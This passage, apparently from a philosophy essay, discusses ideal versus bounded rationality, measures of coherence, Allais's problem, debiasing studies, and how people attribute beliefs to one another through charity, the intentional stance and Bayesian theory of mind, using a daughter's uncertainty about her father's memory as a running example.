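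The proposal sorts most of Carr's examples correctly, and a distinction can be useful even if its edges are unclear, but some cases are still difficult. Brain damage can leave people with the delusion that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else, and when doctors prove them wrong, they invent elaborate explanations. Carr notes that most of us regard this as clearly irrational. Thorstad treats delusional reasoning as avoidable because the human mind can reason in other ways. But he also wants to hold each person's own architecture fixed, and the damage may be a lasting feature of a patient's brain. In that case, either the patient's belief is not irrational or its irrationality depends on more than architecture.

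Tiredness raises the opposite problem. It impairs thinking but isn't constant over time, yet most people would count it in Ruth's favour if she was exhausted when she found the burnt pan.

### Getting closer to the ideal

Even if nobody can reach the ideal, people might be able to get closer to it. An adult who checks some of her beliefs for consistency seems more rational than a child who checks almost none. To make this precise, we need a way to measure how far someone's beliefs are from being coherent, and to show that reducing the distance benefits her.

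In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel measures the distance between a person's degrees of belief and the nearest coherent ones. Suppose Ruth is 60 per cent confident that her father is ill and also 60 per cent confident that he isn't. The nearest pair that adds up to 100 per cent is 50 and 50. One common measure adds the squares of the two gaps, which gives 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

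The table shows what happens if she changes her mind in different ways. The third column shows how much she is certain to lose if she buys a $100 ticket on each claim at the price her beliefs support. The last two columns show her inaccuracy, which is the sum of the squared gaps between her degrees of belief and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0.

| Father is ill | Father is not ill | Certain loss | Inaccuracy if he is ill | Inaccuracy if he is not |
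|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | $20 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | $10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | $0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | $0 | 0.720 | 0.320 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | $20 | 0.340 | 0.740 |

If Ruth lowers her confidence that her father is ill and her confidence that he isn't from 60% each to 55% each, she halves her loss and becomes slightly more accurate whether or not he is ill. Staffel and Glauber De Bona showed that, on suitable measures of loss and accuracy, moving straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs brings such benefits in general. People therefore have a reason to become more coherent even if they will never be perfectly coherent.

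But Ruth can also become coherent by moving further from what her evidence supports. Suppose the bills, the pan and the repeated story support 80 per cent confidence that her father is ill. If she drops to 40 per cent and leaves her confidence that he isn't ill unchanged, she becomes perfectly coherent and bets can no longer guarantee her a loss, but her beliefs will be much less accurate if he is ill. If she instead moves to 70 per cent confidence that he is ill and 50 per cent that he isn't, she is exactly as incoherent as before, but both figures are closer to the 80 and 20 per cent her evidence supports.

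Carr discusses a principle that avoids this problem by measuring how far a person's beliefs are from the ideal ones for their situation, rather than from the nearest coherent ones. Ruth's beliefs improve if at least one of her degrees of belief moves closer to that ideal and none moves further away. This gives the right result for 70 and 50. But it is useful as advice only if Ruth can tell what her evidence supports, which was her original difficulty.

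The digit of pi is a harder case for the principle. Suppose the remote digit is 3, and a man becomes certain of this on a whim. An ideal reasoner would also be certain that it is 3, so his beliefs about the digit are perfect. They are better than those of the woman who sensibly gives each digit a probability of 10 per cent, even though he was right only by luck.

Carr takes a more elaborate example from the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in the eighteenth century that every whole number is the sum of four squares, as 7 is the sum of 4, 1, 1 and 1. In the example, a fictional Lagrange infers this theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. His inference can't lead from truth to falsehood, but most people would call it irrational. Carr's explanation is that we evaluate one another's reasoning so that we can trust what others tell us. People can check only a small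 number of rules, so a community agrees on a few and rejects the rest, including some perfectly reliable ones. On her view, when people can't reason ideally, the best way for them to reason may not be the one closest to the ideal.

A simpler explanation for the man with the whim is that his beliefs look good in this one case only because the principle ignores how he formed them. If he makes a habit of becoming certain of random digits, he will be wrong nine times out of ten. On the measure in the table, his average inaccuracy over the ten digits would be 1.8, compared with 0.9 for the woman.

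### Judging the inquiry

Ideal standards offer no guidance about how to arrive at beliefs. As Wolfgang Schwarz points out, an ideal reasoner cannot learn more by reasoning, because she already knows whatever follows from what she knows. Thorstad therefore wants philosophers to give at least as much attention to how people inquire as to what they end up believing. He accepts "ought implies can" for inquiry, so people are not required to do reasoning that is beyond them. Even reasoning they can do may not be worth the time.

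This lets us ask questions that Bayesian updating leaves out, such as how long a person may take to respond to new evidence. An ideal reasoner responds at once, but the time a human may take depends on how she ought to think the evidence over and how long that takes. Ruth came across the signs weeks apart. If thinking about them sensibly would have included waiting to see what happened next, her delay was not a failing.

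A good way of thinking can still produce a bad result. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, imagines a traveller who wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then takes the first room that meets all her conditions, which is barely satisfactory and costs nearly $150. Satisficing, or taking the first acceptable option, was a reasonable way to choose, but she would probably regret her choice if someone pointed out the comparison. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that sometimes "the rational thing to do is to be irrational", because thinking takes time and effort.

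Simon avoided the paradox by calling behaviour rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. On his view, the traveller booked the right room. Thorstad disagrees, citing a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. There is evidence that they sense they might be wrong, and double-checking every easy-looking sum would be wasteful, so they may have a sensible policy about when to check. If good deliberation made its results rational, "10 cents" would be a rational answer. Thorstad prefers to say that these people follow a rational policy but give an irrational answer.

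Thorstad uses the same separation to deal with a regress. Before the traveller chooses a room, she could choose a way of choosing a room, and before that, a way of choosing that way. If a choice is rational only when she has rationally chosen how to make it, she can never begin. Some economists have tried to solve this mathematically by adding levels until further ones make no difference, but this can take infinitely many levels, and no human faces such a problem. The social theorist Jon Elster thought she should stop at some level and settle for what is good enough. Thorstad objects that she might have to deliberate about what counts as good enough, and the regress would continue.

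In his own solution, each level is a separate question with its own answer. People face only the first few questions, because they can't deliberate at the twelfth level, and the right answer to a high-level question may be not to think about it. I think this avoids the regress, because a habit can be good even if nobody chose it.

 

This separation leaves two problems. Thorstad describes a mother who is so busy with work and paying for food that she takes out a loan she can't repay, and her family is evicted. He thinks that she divided her attention rationally, but that taking the loan was irrational and her family can blame her for it. That blame is doubtful, because if she used her attention as well as anyone in her position could have, it is hard to see what more her family could fairly have expected. Savage's problem also remains for the bet itself. If the only rational bet is the one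 with the highest expected utility, and the probabilities have to be coherent, then the only rational bet is on the true digit.

In *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), Thorstad sets out his account of inquiry at greater length and judges ways of inquiring by their consequences. He leans towards the view that there is only one kind of rationality, which depends on human limits. He points out that nobody recognises a special kind of rational action for people who can lift five tons. Karlan, in *On non-ideal individual epistemology*, also sketches a way for philosophers who study limited thinkers to challenge the defenders of ideals more directly. But Thorstad's comparison with lifting is imperfect. A weight that Beth can't lift makes no difference to what she should do, whereas two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, however limited the person who holds them. We need a standard for beliefs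 to judge whether an inquiry succeeded, as well as a standard for inquiry to decide what to ask of people.

### Do people accept the standards?

Some of people's departures from the ideal may be refusals to follow it, though the argument so far has treated them as failures. The best-known test of this is a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. Suppose a person will draw one of 100 numbered lottery tickets at random. She first chooses between A and B, and then between C and D.

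| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it is certain, and D, because its prize is much larger and almost as likely as C's. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they give no reason to prefer either option in a pair. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. This follows from independence, one of the conditions behind expected utility. Savage himself chose A and D when he first saw the problem. After laying it out as a lottery, he decided that choosing D was a mistake.

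In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students Allais's problem, showed them an argument against their choices, and let them choose again. Most of the students who had violated the axiom kept their original choices. A person can understand the argument and still value certainty for its own sake, so these students may have been rejecting the standard rather than failing to meet it.

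Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck approached the question differently in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They let people decide, with money at stake, which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. Participants whose choices broke a rule they had picked got a chance to reconsider. Many people had wanted to follow the standard rules, and many changed their choices to fit them. This is better evidence of error than an economist's disapproval, because the participants had picked the rules themselves. It doesn't quite contradict the earlier result. A rule can look attractive when stated generally and less so when it costs someone a certain $500,000, and pointing out a conflict may pressure people to resolve it.

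If the standards are right and people fall short because their minds are limited, those with greater cognitive ability should give the textbook answers more often. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West examined whether they do. Students with higher scores on university admission tests were more likely to obey the conjunction rule in the Linda problem and to solve problems in logic, but they were no more likely to give the Bayesian answer on some base-rate problems, including the cab problem. Stanovich and West took agreement among the more able students as a sign that a standard was appropriate. It is a fairly weak sign, because these students may have had more practice with such problems or been better at guessing what the researchers wanted.

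In later experiments, Stanovich and West found that cognitive ability made little difference to several biases, including anchoring, when each participant saw only one version of a question. This matters for the claim that people can't do better, because if the errors came simply from a lack of mental capacity, people with more of it should make fewer of them. People often seem to err because they don't notice that a rule applies.

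Another possibility is that people have a different idea of good judgement. *The "reasonable irrationality" principle* (Grossmann, 2020) describes research by Grossmann and his colleagues on the words "rational" and "reasonable". They analysed news reports, soap operas, Supreme Court opinions and more than a century of books, and found that people associate "rational" with abstract, analytical and individual thinking, and "reasonable" with attention to context and to other people. People also expect a rational person to search for the best option and a reasonable person to accept one that is good enough, which is close to Simon's distinction between maximising and satisficing.

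The researchers then had people play games, such as deciding how much of $10 to share with a stranger. Players shared more when thinking about what was reasonable than when thinking about what was rational. The distinction also appeared among bankers, street merchants and villagers in Pakistan. When choosing representatives for a dispute, people preferred a rational person for their own side and a reasonable one for the other.

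Grossmann concludes that people often understand the economists' standard and prefer a different one. That may be true when the standard is selfishness, but the ideal standards do not require people to be selfish. Someone who cares about fairness can maximise her expected utility by giving away $5. The research shows that many people dislike what they call rationality, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept a rule against being confident of both a claim and its negation.

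### Can people learn to meet them?

Training studies test more directly what people can do. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared two computer tutorials. One taught people to put probabilities into Bayes' rule, and the other taught them to turn the probabilities into natural frequencies, like the 8 women with cancer among 103 with positive mammograms. Both helped people solve new problems, but those who learned to use frequencies improved more at first and kept more of what they had learned.

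Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested training against six biases, including anchoring and the tendency to look for evidence that confirms one's beliefs. In a single session, participants either played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback or watched an instructional video. Immediately afterwards, the games had reduced bias by at least 32 per cent and the videos by at least 19 per cent. Two months or more later, the reductions were still at least 24 and 19 per cent, respectively.

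Tests like these can exaggerate the benefit of training, because people may learn to recognise a type of question without thinking differently elsewhere. In a later experiment by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge, students took the training either before or after they worked on a business case, and didn't know that the two were connected. Those trained first were less likely to choose a poor solution that fitted their initial hypothesis. This is encouraging, but one business case is far from proof that the training works everywhere, and most of the bias in the earlier study remained after training.

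These results weaken the premise that people cannot meet the standards, but only for some of them. No training will enable anyone to believe every consequence of the axioms of arithmetic or to check 140 beliefs in every combination. But people can correct many of the errors in the famous experiments. They can learn to use base rates, and Thorstad notes that those who see that they have ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" often take the answer back. The impossibility of logical omniscience doesn't excuse that mistake.

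"Can" also has more than one meaning. Carr writes that in one sense she can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend, because her skeleton allows it and she would only need a few years of stretching, but in another sense she can't, because she would fall if she tried now. Similarly, a doctor who has never learned about natural frequencies may be unable to interpret a mammogram correctly this afternoon, but could learn to by tomorrow. It would be harsh to blame her for this afternoon's answer if nobody had ever taught her, but not to expect her to learn, since her patients depend on her answers.

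Ruth's case falls between those of the doctor and the woman with the digit of pi. She can't compare everything she remembers about her father, but she could learn which signs of memory loss matter. Her sister may be right that she ought to have put the signs together, but people who need training to meet a standard are the least likely to have met it untrained.

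## Can we tell what people believe without assuming that they are rational?

We can tell very little about a person's beliefs from her behaviour unless we assume something about how she thinks. People often fall short of the ideal standards, but if we ignore those standards, we need some other assumption to work out what someone believes.

Suppose a man looks at a grey sky and leaves home without an umbrella. He may believe that it won't rain. He may expect rain but enjoy getting wet, or he may expect rain, hate getting wet, and believe that his umbrella is at the office. Even if he maximises his expected utility, his choice tells us only a little. Let p be his degree of belief that it will rain, w how much he would dislike getting wet, and c how much he dislikes carrying an umbrella. He leaves it at home if

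p × w < c

Suppose a man leaves his umbrella at home. If getting wet would bother him five times as much as carrying the umbrella, he must think the chance of rain is below 20 per cent. If the two would bother him equally, he could be 95 per cent sure of rain. To work out his beliefs, we need to know his desires, and vice versa. Even these conclusions depend on assuming that his actions tend to serve his desires. Without that assumption, he might be certain of rain and hate getting wet, yet leave his umbrella behind just as readily.

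Asking people what they believe helps, but not if their answers are our only evidence. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, considers a theory on which people believe exactly what they would affirm. On this theory, a man could sincerely say "It's going to pour" without being any more likely to take an umbrella. Yet we regularly use people's beliefs to predict what they will do. In one of Cherniak's examples, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a hidden photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and watches where the owner runs. The trick works because she wants to keep the photograph, believes that fire would destroy it, and infers that she should rescue it.

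### The principle of charity

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate a completely unfamiliar language. To find the word for "not", the linguist can look for one that turns sentences people accept into sentences they reject. Quine thought that if a speaker then seems to accept both a sentence and its negation, the linguist should suspect a mistranslation before concluding that the speaker believes a contradiction. Philosophers call this advice the principle of charity.

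Donald Davidson extended charity from logic to beliefs in general. He held that to understand other people at all, "we must count them right in most matters", because we can identify a false belief only against a background of true ones. If someone seemed to think that umbrellas were alive and grew on trees, and that people ate them, we would start to doubt that his beliefs were about umbrellas.

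Davidson also argued that an all-knowing interpreter could understand us only by sharing most of our beliefs, and that most of our beliefs must therefore be true. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, replied that this begs the question, because if understanding requires shared beliefs, an all-knowing interpreter could understand us only if most of our beliefs were already true. Colin McGinn objected to Davidson's starting point, arguing that we can see which objects people deal with and so get some idea of what their beliefs are about without first assuming that those beliefs are true.

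Davidson's point about background is still plausible for ordinary matters. But someone who is right about most matters can still be wrong about any particular one, so we can't use this kind of charity to work out what Ruth thinks about her father's memory.

In *Rationality and Charity* (1983), Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett distinguished five versions of the principle of charity, which differ in strength. The weakest is that we should not assume in advance that people are irrational, and the strongest is that we should never interpret them as irrational. They defended the middle one, which allows us to call people irrational only if we have an evidence-supported account of what they are doing instead of following the standard. For example, the philosopher Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. A translator who removed the contradiction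 would misrepresent him, because he was deliberately challenging the rule against contradictions.

Thagard and Nisbett thought charity was easier to defend for choices than for inferences, because so many beliefs and desires could lie behind any action. If people bet badly in an experiment, a defender of charity can always say that they were paying for amusement. Thagard and Nisbett replied that this may be true but needs separate evidence.

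They also warned that charity about people's reasoning can make us less charitable about their motives. If we assume that others reason perfectly, we may attribute their disagreement with us to self-interest. Ruth's sister makes a similar mistake if she is so confident in Ruth's ability to reason that she concludes Ruth is lying.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that being rational is part of what it is to have beliefs. We take what he called the intentional stance towards a person, an animal or a machine when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given what it can perceive, and which desires it ought to have, given its needs. We then predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. A chess player can often predict a computer's moves this way without knowing anything about its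 program.

Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of what it means to say that someone has a belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an observer can make educated guesses about. On the second, it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on interpretation. What an ideal reasoner would believe is at most evidence of what a person believes on the first view, but it might help determine what the person believes on the second.

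Dennett thought the intentional stance fails when people are irrational. If someone contradicts himself, we can say he doesn't mean what he says or that he has an irrational set of beliefs, and Dennett found neither description stable. Stich answered with a reasoning problem devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. A person sees four cards, each with one half masked. Two cards show only their left half, one with a circle and one without. The other two show only their right half, also one with a circle and one without. She has to say which hidden halves she needs to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right.

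She needs to check the card with a circle on the left and the card with no circle on the right, because only these could break the rule. In one group of 128 university students, five got this right. Many people choose only the first card. When the experimenter uncovers the other one and reveals a circle on its left, some of them agree that the rule is false but still insist that they needed to see only the first card. Their position makes little sense, but we can easily say what they believe.

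Stich also considered an argument from evolution, based on some of Dennett's remarks. True beliefs usually help animals survive, so natural selection should have given us ways of thinking that mostly lead to the truth. Stich replied that selection can favour frequent errors if they do little harm. When researchers gave rats food with a distinctive taste and then made them ill with radiation, the rats avoided that taste afterwards, even when the radiation came up to 12 hours after the meal. If most illnesses in wild rats have nothing to do with food, this habit will usually lead them to the wrong conclusion. But it may still help them survive, because a rat that eats poison a second time may die.

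### Mistakes we can imagine making

Stich proposed that when we attribute beliefs to people, we assume they are similar to us, not that they are ideally rational. We can easily describe the beliefs of someone who fails Wason's problem because we can imagine failing it ourselves. We are unable to describe a person's beliefs only when we can't imagine making their error, as when they flatly assert and deny the same thing at once.

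Richard Grandy had suggested something similar in 1973 under the name "principle of humanity". On this principle, we should attribute to people the beliefs and desires we would expect to have in their position, including mistaken beliefs. Suppose it is about to rain, and the man without an umbrella has accidentally read yesterday's forecast, which was for dry weather. An interpreter who wanted to give him as many true beliefs as possible might say that he expects rain and doesn't mind getting wet. Under the principle of humanity, we would say that he expects a dry day, as anyone who had read that forecast would. The second explanation is clearly better. Davidson's defenders reply that his developed version of charity also allows for errors that are easy to explain, so his view may be close to Grandy's.

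The principle of humanity is a better guide to Ruth's mind than an ideal standard is. Her sister should ask what a tired daughter who came across the signs weeks apart would think, and the answer could well be "I'm not sure". But the principle relies on imagining someone else's position, which people can get wrong. Because the sister heard about the bills, the pan and the repeated story all at once, she may wrongly believe that she would have seen the pattern in Ruth's place.

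### Cohen's argument

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted in 2008), offered a different reason for assuming that people are rational. He noted that psychologists were reporting serious and systematic errors among students, while modern societies recruited the people who ran their most sophisticated institutions from those same students. He argued that no experiment could show that ordinary people lack the ability to reason well:

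1. Standards of reasoning rest on intuitions, meaning people's untutored judgements about whether particular inferences are good. A theory of good reasoning is the simplest set of rules that fits most of these judgements.
2. A psychological theory of people's underlying ability to reason, their competence, has to explain the same judgements and simplifies them in the same way.
3. The two theories therefore contain the same rules, so people's competence matches the standard.
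4. Any errors that experiments reveal must come from something that interferes with this competence, such as inattention or poor memory.

Cohen compared reasoning to grammar. English speakers often produce ungrammatical sentences when they are tired or distracted, but a linguist wouldn't conclude that they don't know English. Cohen accepted that some experiments reveal genuine illusions. He thought that others merely test people's education, or find a fallacy where there is none because the experimenter has chosen the wrong standard or misapplied the right one.

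The first step is the weakest. In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, Stich and Nisbett (1980) had already collected bad rules that seem right to many people. One is the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a number becomes more likely to come up the longer it has failed to. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, endorsed it in a logic textbook. Another is the rule that a treatment works if most of the patients who receive it recover. In one set of figures, 581 of 664 treated patients recovered, as did 287 of 328 untreated ones. Both rates are 87.5 per cent, so the figures give no reason to think that the treatment works. Yet many people conclude from them that it does, and they accept the general rule too.

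Many people would give up these rules if a teacher explained the problem. But if the argument relies on this, the standard no longer rests on untutored intuitions, and the argument doesn't show that people follow the standard before they are taught.

Stich added that if competence in reasoning is like competence in a language, we should expect it to vary. Korean and English speakers know different grammars, and neither is the correct one. If people also differ in their reasoning competence, Cohen has to say whose competence sets the standard. He could say that each person's own competence is right for them, but then no inference that fits it can be stupid. He could choose the majority's competence instead, but then a common error would no longer count as an error.

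Thagard and Nisbett pointed out that standards of reasoning also improve. Unlike English grammar, methods of inference are better than they were 400 years ago, largely because people developed probability theory and modern logic and used them to correct their intuitions.

Stich and Nisbett proposed that we judge inferences by the rules experts accept after reflection. This explains why many people defer to statisticians, but Coppée was an expert of a kind, so expert approval can't be what makes a rule correct. The gambler's fallacy is an error because a fair roulette wheel's past results don't affect its next one. Similarly, the betting and accuracy arguments for coherence don't depend on how many people find it intuitive. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich later rejected the whole idea of choosing between ways of thinking by bringing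 rules and intuitions into agreement.

Even if Cohen were right, his argument wouldn't help Ruth's sister. He accepted that people with perfect competence still make mistakes when they use it. Ruth's beliefs depend on how she actually reasoned about her father, not on how well she could have reasoned without distractions.

### Minimal rationality

Cherniak looked for a position between assuming perfect rationality and assuming none. He argued that to have beliefs at all, a person must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful to her given what she believes and wants. She must also remove some of the inconsistencies among her beliefs, and must not do too many things that make no sense given her beliefs and desires. Without this last condition, someone who acted at random would eventually do enough sensible things to count as believing almost anything.

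Suppose a woman lives below a dam and doesn't want to drown. She seems to believe that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. If she never drew any useful conclusion from such beliefs, in this case or any other, we would have no reason to say that she had them. But a single failure doesn't show that she lacks them, since she may be half asleep or may not have thought of the dam.

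Cherniak's conditions form a scale. Each row of the table demands more than the one above it.

| Standard | Sound inferences the person must make |
|---|---|
| Believing whatever one would affirm | none |
| Minimal rationality, needed to have beliefs | some of those that seem useful |
| What a person ought to infer, given her limits | all those that seem useful and that she is able to make |
| Ideal rationality | all those that seem useful |
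| Closure | all of them |

Dennett had objected that any standard short of perfection would be arbitrary. Cherniak answered that we can use psychology to work out which inferences to expect, because some are harder than others and people can use only the beliefs they have in mind. Suppose a man believes that his trumpet playing always makes his landlord angry. It would be very strange if he had this in mind while playing and couldn't work out that he was about to annoy the landlord. It would be much less strange if he had learned about the landlord's temper last year and hadn't thought of it since.

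This doesn't give us a precise threshold, and Cherniak didn't think we needed one. We can warn someone not to sit on a fragile antique chair without knowing exactly how much weight it will bear. The vagueness matters more when people disagree about a particular inference. Minimal rationality requires Ruth to draw some conclusions from what she has seen, but not necessarily the one her sister has in mind.

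### How people read one another

Philosophers' arguments about how we should interpret people don't settle how we actually do it. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum studied this by showing people simple animations of a figure moving around obstacles towards one of three marked places. People judged which place the figure was heading for, and the researchers compared these judgments with those of a computer model that assumed the figure usually took an efficient route. Under this assumption, a figure that walks past a gap in a wall is probably not heading for the place just behind the gap. If the wall is solid, the same path is much weaker evidence about the figure's goal. The model's judgments were close to people's, especially when it allowed for the figure changing its goal on the way.

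In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), the same researchers had people infer beliefs and desires together from animations of a hungry student who leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are two parking spaces and three kinds of truck (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), and he can see only the nearer space from his office. In one animation, the Korean truck is in the nearer space, but he walks past it until he can see the far space. He sees the Lebanese truck there and turns back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be in the far space, even though that truck never appears in the animation.

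The model reached its conclusions by Bayes' rule:

P(belief and desire given path) ∝ P(path given belief and desire) × P(belief and desire)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The assumption of rationality is in the first term on the right, because a path is more probable if it makes sense for someone with that belief and desire. The model's answers correlated at 0.90 with people's average ratings of what the student wanted and at 0.76 with their ratings of what he had believed. A version of the model that assumed he knew from the start where every truck was did worse.

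These experiments are good evidence that people expect others to act sensibly on what they know. But the student only had to look at a truck and remember it, so the experiments don't show that people expect others to notice every consequence of what they have seen over several weeks.

*An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation* (Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people expect others to respond to arguments as they do themselves. In the first study, 232 people read six short dialogues containing doubtful arguments, such as the claim that a policy is safe because research has found no harm. They also read four in which a friend or an enemy, who was either a doctor or a musician, gave an opinion of an invented medical product. Half rated how convinced they were of each conclusion, from 0 to 100, and the others rated how convinced a person in the dialogue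 should be.

The averages were almost the same, at 46 for oneself and 47 for the other person on the doubtful arguments, and 49 and 48 on the medical product. The researchers calculated that the results for the arguments were about 27 times as probable if the difference between the groups was small or zero as if it was larger. This figure may not be reliable, because they describe their tests as tests for paired answers, but different people answered the two questions.

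The wording of the question is a more serious problem. Asking how convinced someone *should* be may lead people to evaluate the argument rather than predict what she will believe. Ruth's sister could agree that she and Ruth should both be convinced and still recognise that Ruth isn't.

The second study did ask for predictions. The researchers asked 100 people in Britain to rate the expertise and trustworthiness of Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, and Keir Starmer, then the Labour leader of the opposition. Participants also estimated how a staunch supporter of each man would rate him. They then read that the politician had backed a new economic policy, and judged how appropriate they found it and how appropriate the supporter would find it. The researchers used the first set of ratings to calculate what someone who followed Bayes' rule would think of the policy.

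| Whose view | Expertise | Trustworthiness | Bayesian prediction for the policy | Actual rating of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, of Sunak | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Sunak supporter, as imagined | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Participants, of Starmer | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Starmer supporter, as imagined | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The ratings rise and fall with the predictions but are between 4 and 12 points higher. Participants expected supporters to trust their own leader and to judge his policy accordingly. This fits both Bayesian updating and the simpler idea that loyal supporters like whatever their leader proposes. The researchers didn't test the two explanations against each other, so the study is weak evidence that people expect others to follow Bayes' rule.

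### From "p implies q" to "you believe q"

To attribute beliefs to someone, we have to assume that she is rational enough for those beliefs to help explain what she does. This often justifies crediting her with the obvious consequences of what she believes. If a colleague believes that tomorrow's only meeting is in London, we can say that she believes it isn't in Paris, even if she has never thought about Paris. But the general argument "you believe p, p implies q, so you believe q" is invalid. Many people accept the axioms of arithmetic but have no idea whether those axioms imply Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

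The argument can fail even when the step is easy. Cherniak imagines having proved that p implies q, and later proving p. He needs q to finish another proof, but hasn't yet noticed that he can now infer it. He ought to infer q, since that would be easy and useful, but until he notices, he believes p without believing q. Ruth's sister might likewise be wrong that Ruth has reached the conclusion, even if Ruth has everything she needs to reach it.

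Even an ideal reasoner may hold several beliefs without accepting a conclusion that depends on all of them. Suppose Ruth is 80 per cent sure that her father forgot the bills, 80 per cent sure that he forgot the pan, and 80 per cent sure that he didn't realise he was repeating his story. We could reasonably say that she believes each one. But her confidence that all three are true could be as low as 40 per cent without breaking any law of probability, because her three 20 per cent doubts can add up to 60 per cent. If it would take all three to convince her that his memory is failing, she can be unsure that it is and still be coherent.

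Her sister would learn more from what else Ruth has done. If Ruth has taken over the bills, had the gas cut off and asked a doctor about memory tests, she has probably put the signs together, whatever she says. These actions don't prove it, because someone who was only worried might take the same precautions. But they are better evidence of how Ruth has reasoned than the bills and the burnt pan, which are mainly evidence about her father.

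## Is it disrespectful to infer someone's beliefs from what a rational person would believe?

Ruth's sister may be wrong about what Ruth thinks. Many people would add that she has treated Ruth badly, because Ruth told her what she thought and she answered that Ruth must think something else. This objection from respect starts from the familiar point that Ruth may not believe what an ideal reasoner in her place would believe. It then adds three steps:

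1. Ruth says that she isn't sure, and people usually know what they believe better than others do.
2. Someone who insists that Ruth believes her father is ill anyway is overruling her account of her own mind because of abilities she doesn't have.
3. This fails to respect her.

Everything before the last step gives reasons to doubt the inference. The last step is a moral claim, and it needs its own argument.

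### Three inferences

People often reason, "You accept p, so you accept q." Suppose Ruth said years ago of a neighbour that people who can't manage their bills shouldn't live alone. Now her father can't manage his, and her sister says, "So you want to put Dad in a home." But Ruth may never have connected her old remark with her father, and if she did, she might take it back. Her sister accuses her of wanting to send their father away, when she may only have failed to check an old opinion against a new case. Voters often face the same charge. A man who supports a tax freeze may be told that he wants the library to close, although he has never seen the council's budget.

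It can be unfair to infer that someone knew a fact because they saw it written down. Suppose a landlord receives an engineer's report with a dangerous carbon monoxide reading on the fourth page. He skims it, doesn't understand the figure and files the report. When a tenant falls ill, people say that he had the report, so he knew. If he did know, he was willing to let his tenant be poisoned. In fact he was careless, which may be a serious fault, but a different one. His accusers make this mistake easily because they already know what the figure means. When something seems obvious to us, we can easily think that people who don't know it are choosing to disregard it.

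People also say, "If you believed that, you would act differently." When a doctor who smokes tells her patients that smoking kills, they conclude that she doesn't mean it. But she may be addicted, or may have kept putting off quitting for ten years. The patients may be accusing her of insincerity when her problem is a lack of willpower.

Some beliefs have little effect on behaviour even without a temptation like cigarettes. In *Engaging with "Fringe" Beliefs*, McCormick (2023) asked her friends, many of them academic philosophers, about their superstitions. They mentioned that hanging out laundry on New Year's Day brings bad luck, and that tapping the dashboard seven times before a long drive brings good luck. McCormick warns that if we count only states that respond to evidence and lead to the expected behaviour as beliefs, we may have to say that people have far fewer beliefs than we thought.

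It is sometimes right to infer that someone is insincere. McCormick thinks that some politicians who alleged election fraud clearly didn't believe it and expected the claim to make them more popular. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that lasting disagreement is a sign of dishonesty. But the politicians had a motive to lie, which is better evidence of insincerity than a gap between what someone says and what a rational person would do.

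### Inaccurate, unfair or wrong

Someone who objects to these inferences may mean that they are inaccurate, that they demand too much, or that they wrong the person. An inference can be open to one of these complaints and not the others. Suppose a passenger sees on the board that the train is late and assumes that the man beside him knows it too. The man hasn't looked up, so the passenger is mistaken, but he has demanded nothing of the man and hardly wronged him.

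Ruth's sister could also accept that Ruth is unsure and still tell her, "You should have worked it out by now." That may be an unfair demand if Ruth was exhausted, even though it attributes no false belief to her. Or suppose Ruth does know and is lying. Her sister's conclusion is accurate, and it is fair to expect honesty. But Ruth might still feel wronged if her sister reached that conclusion without listening to anything Ruth said.

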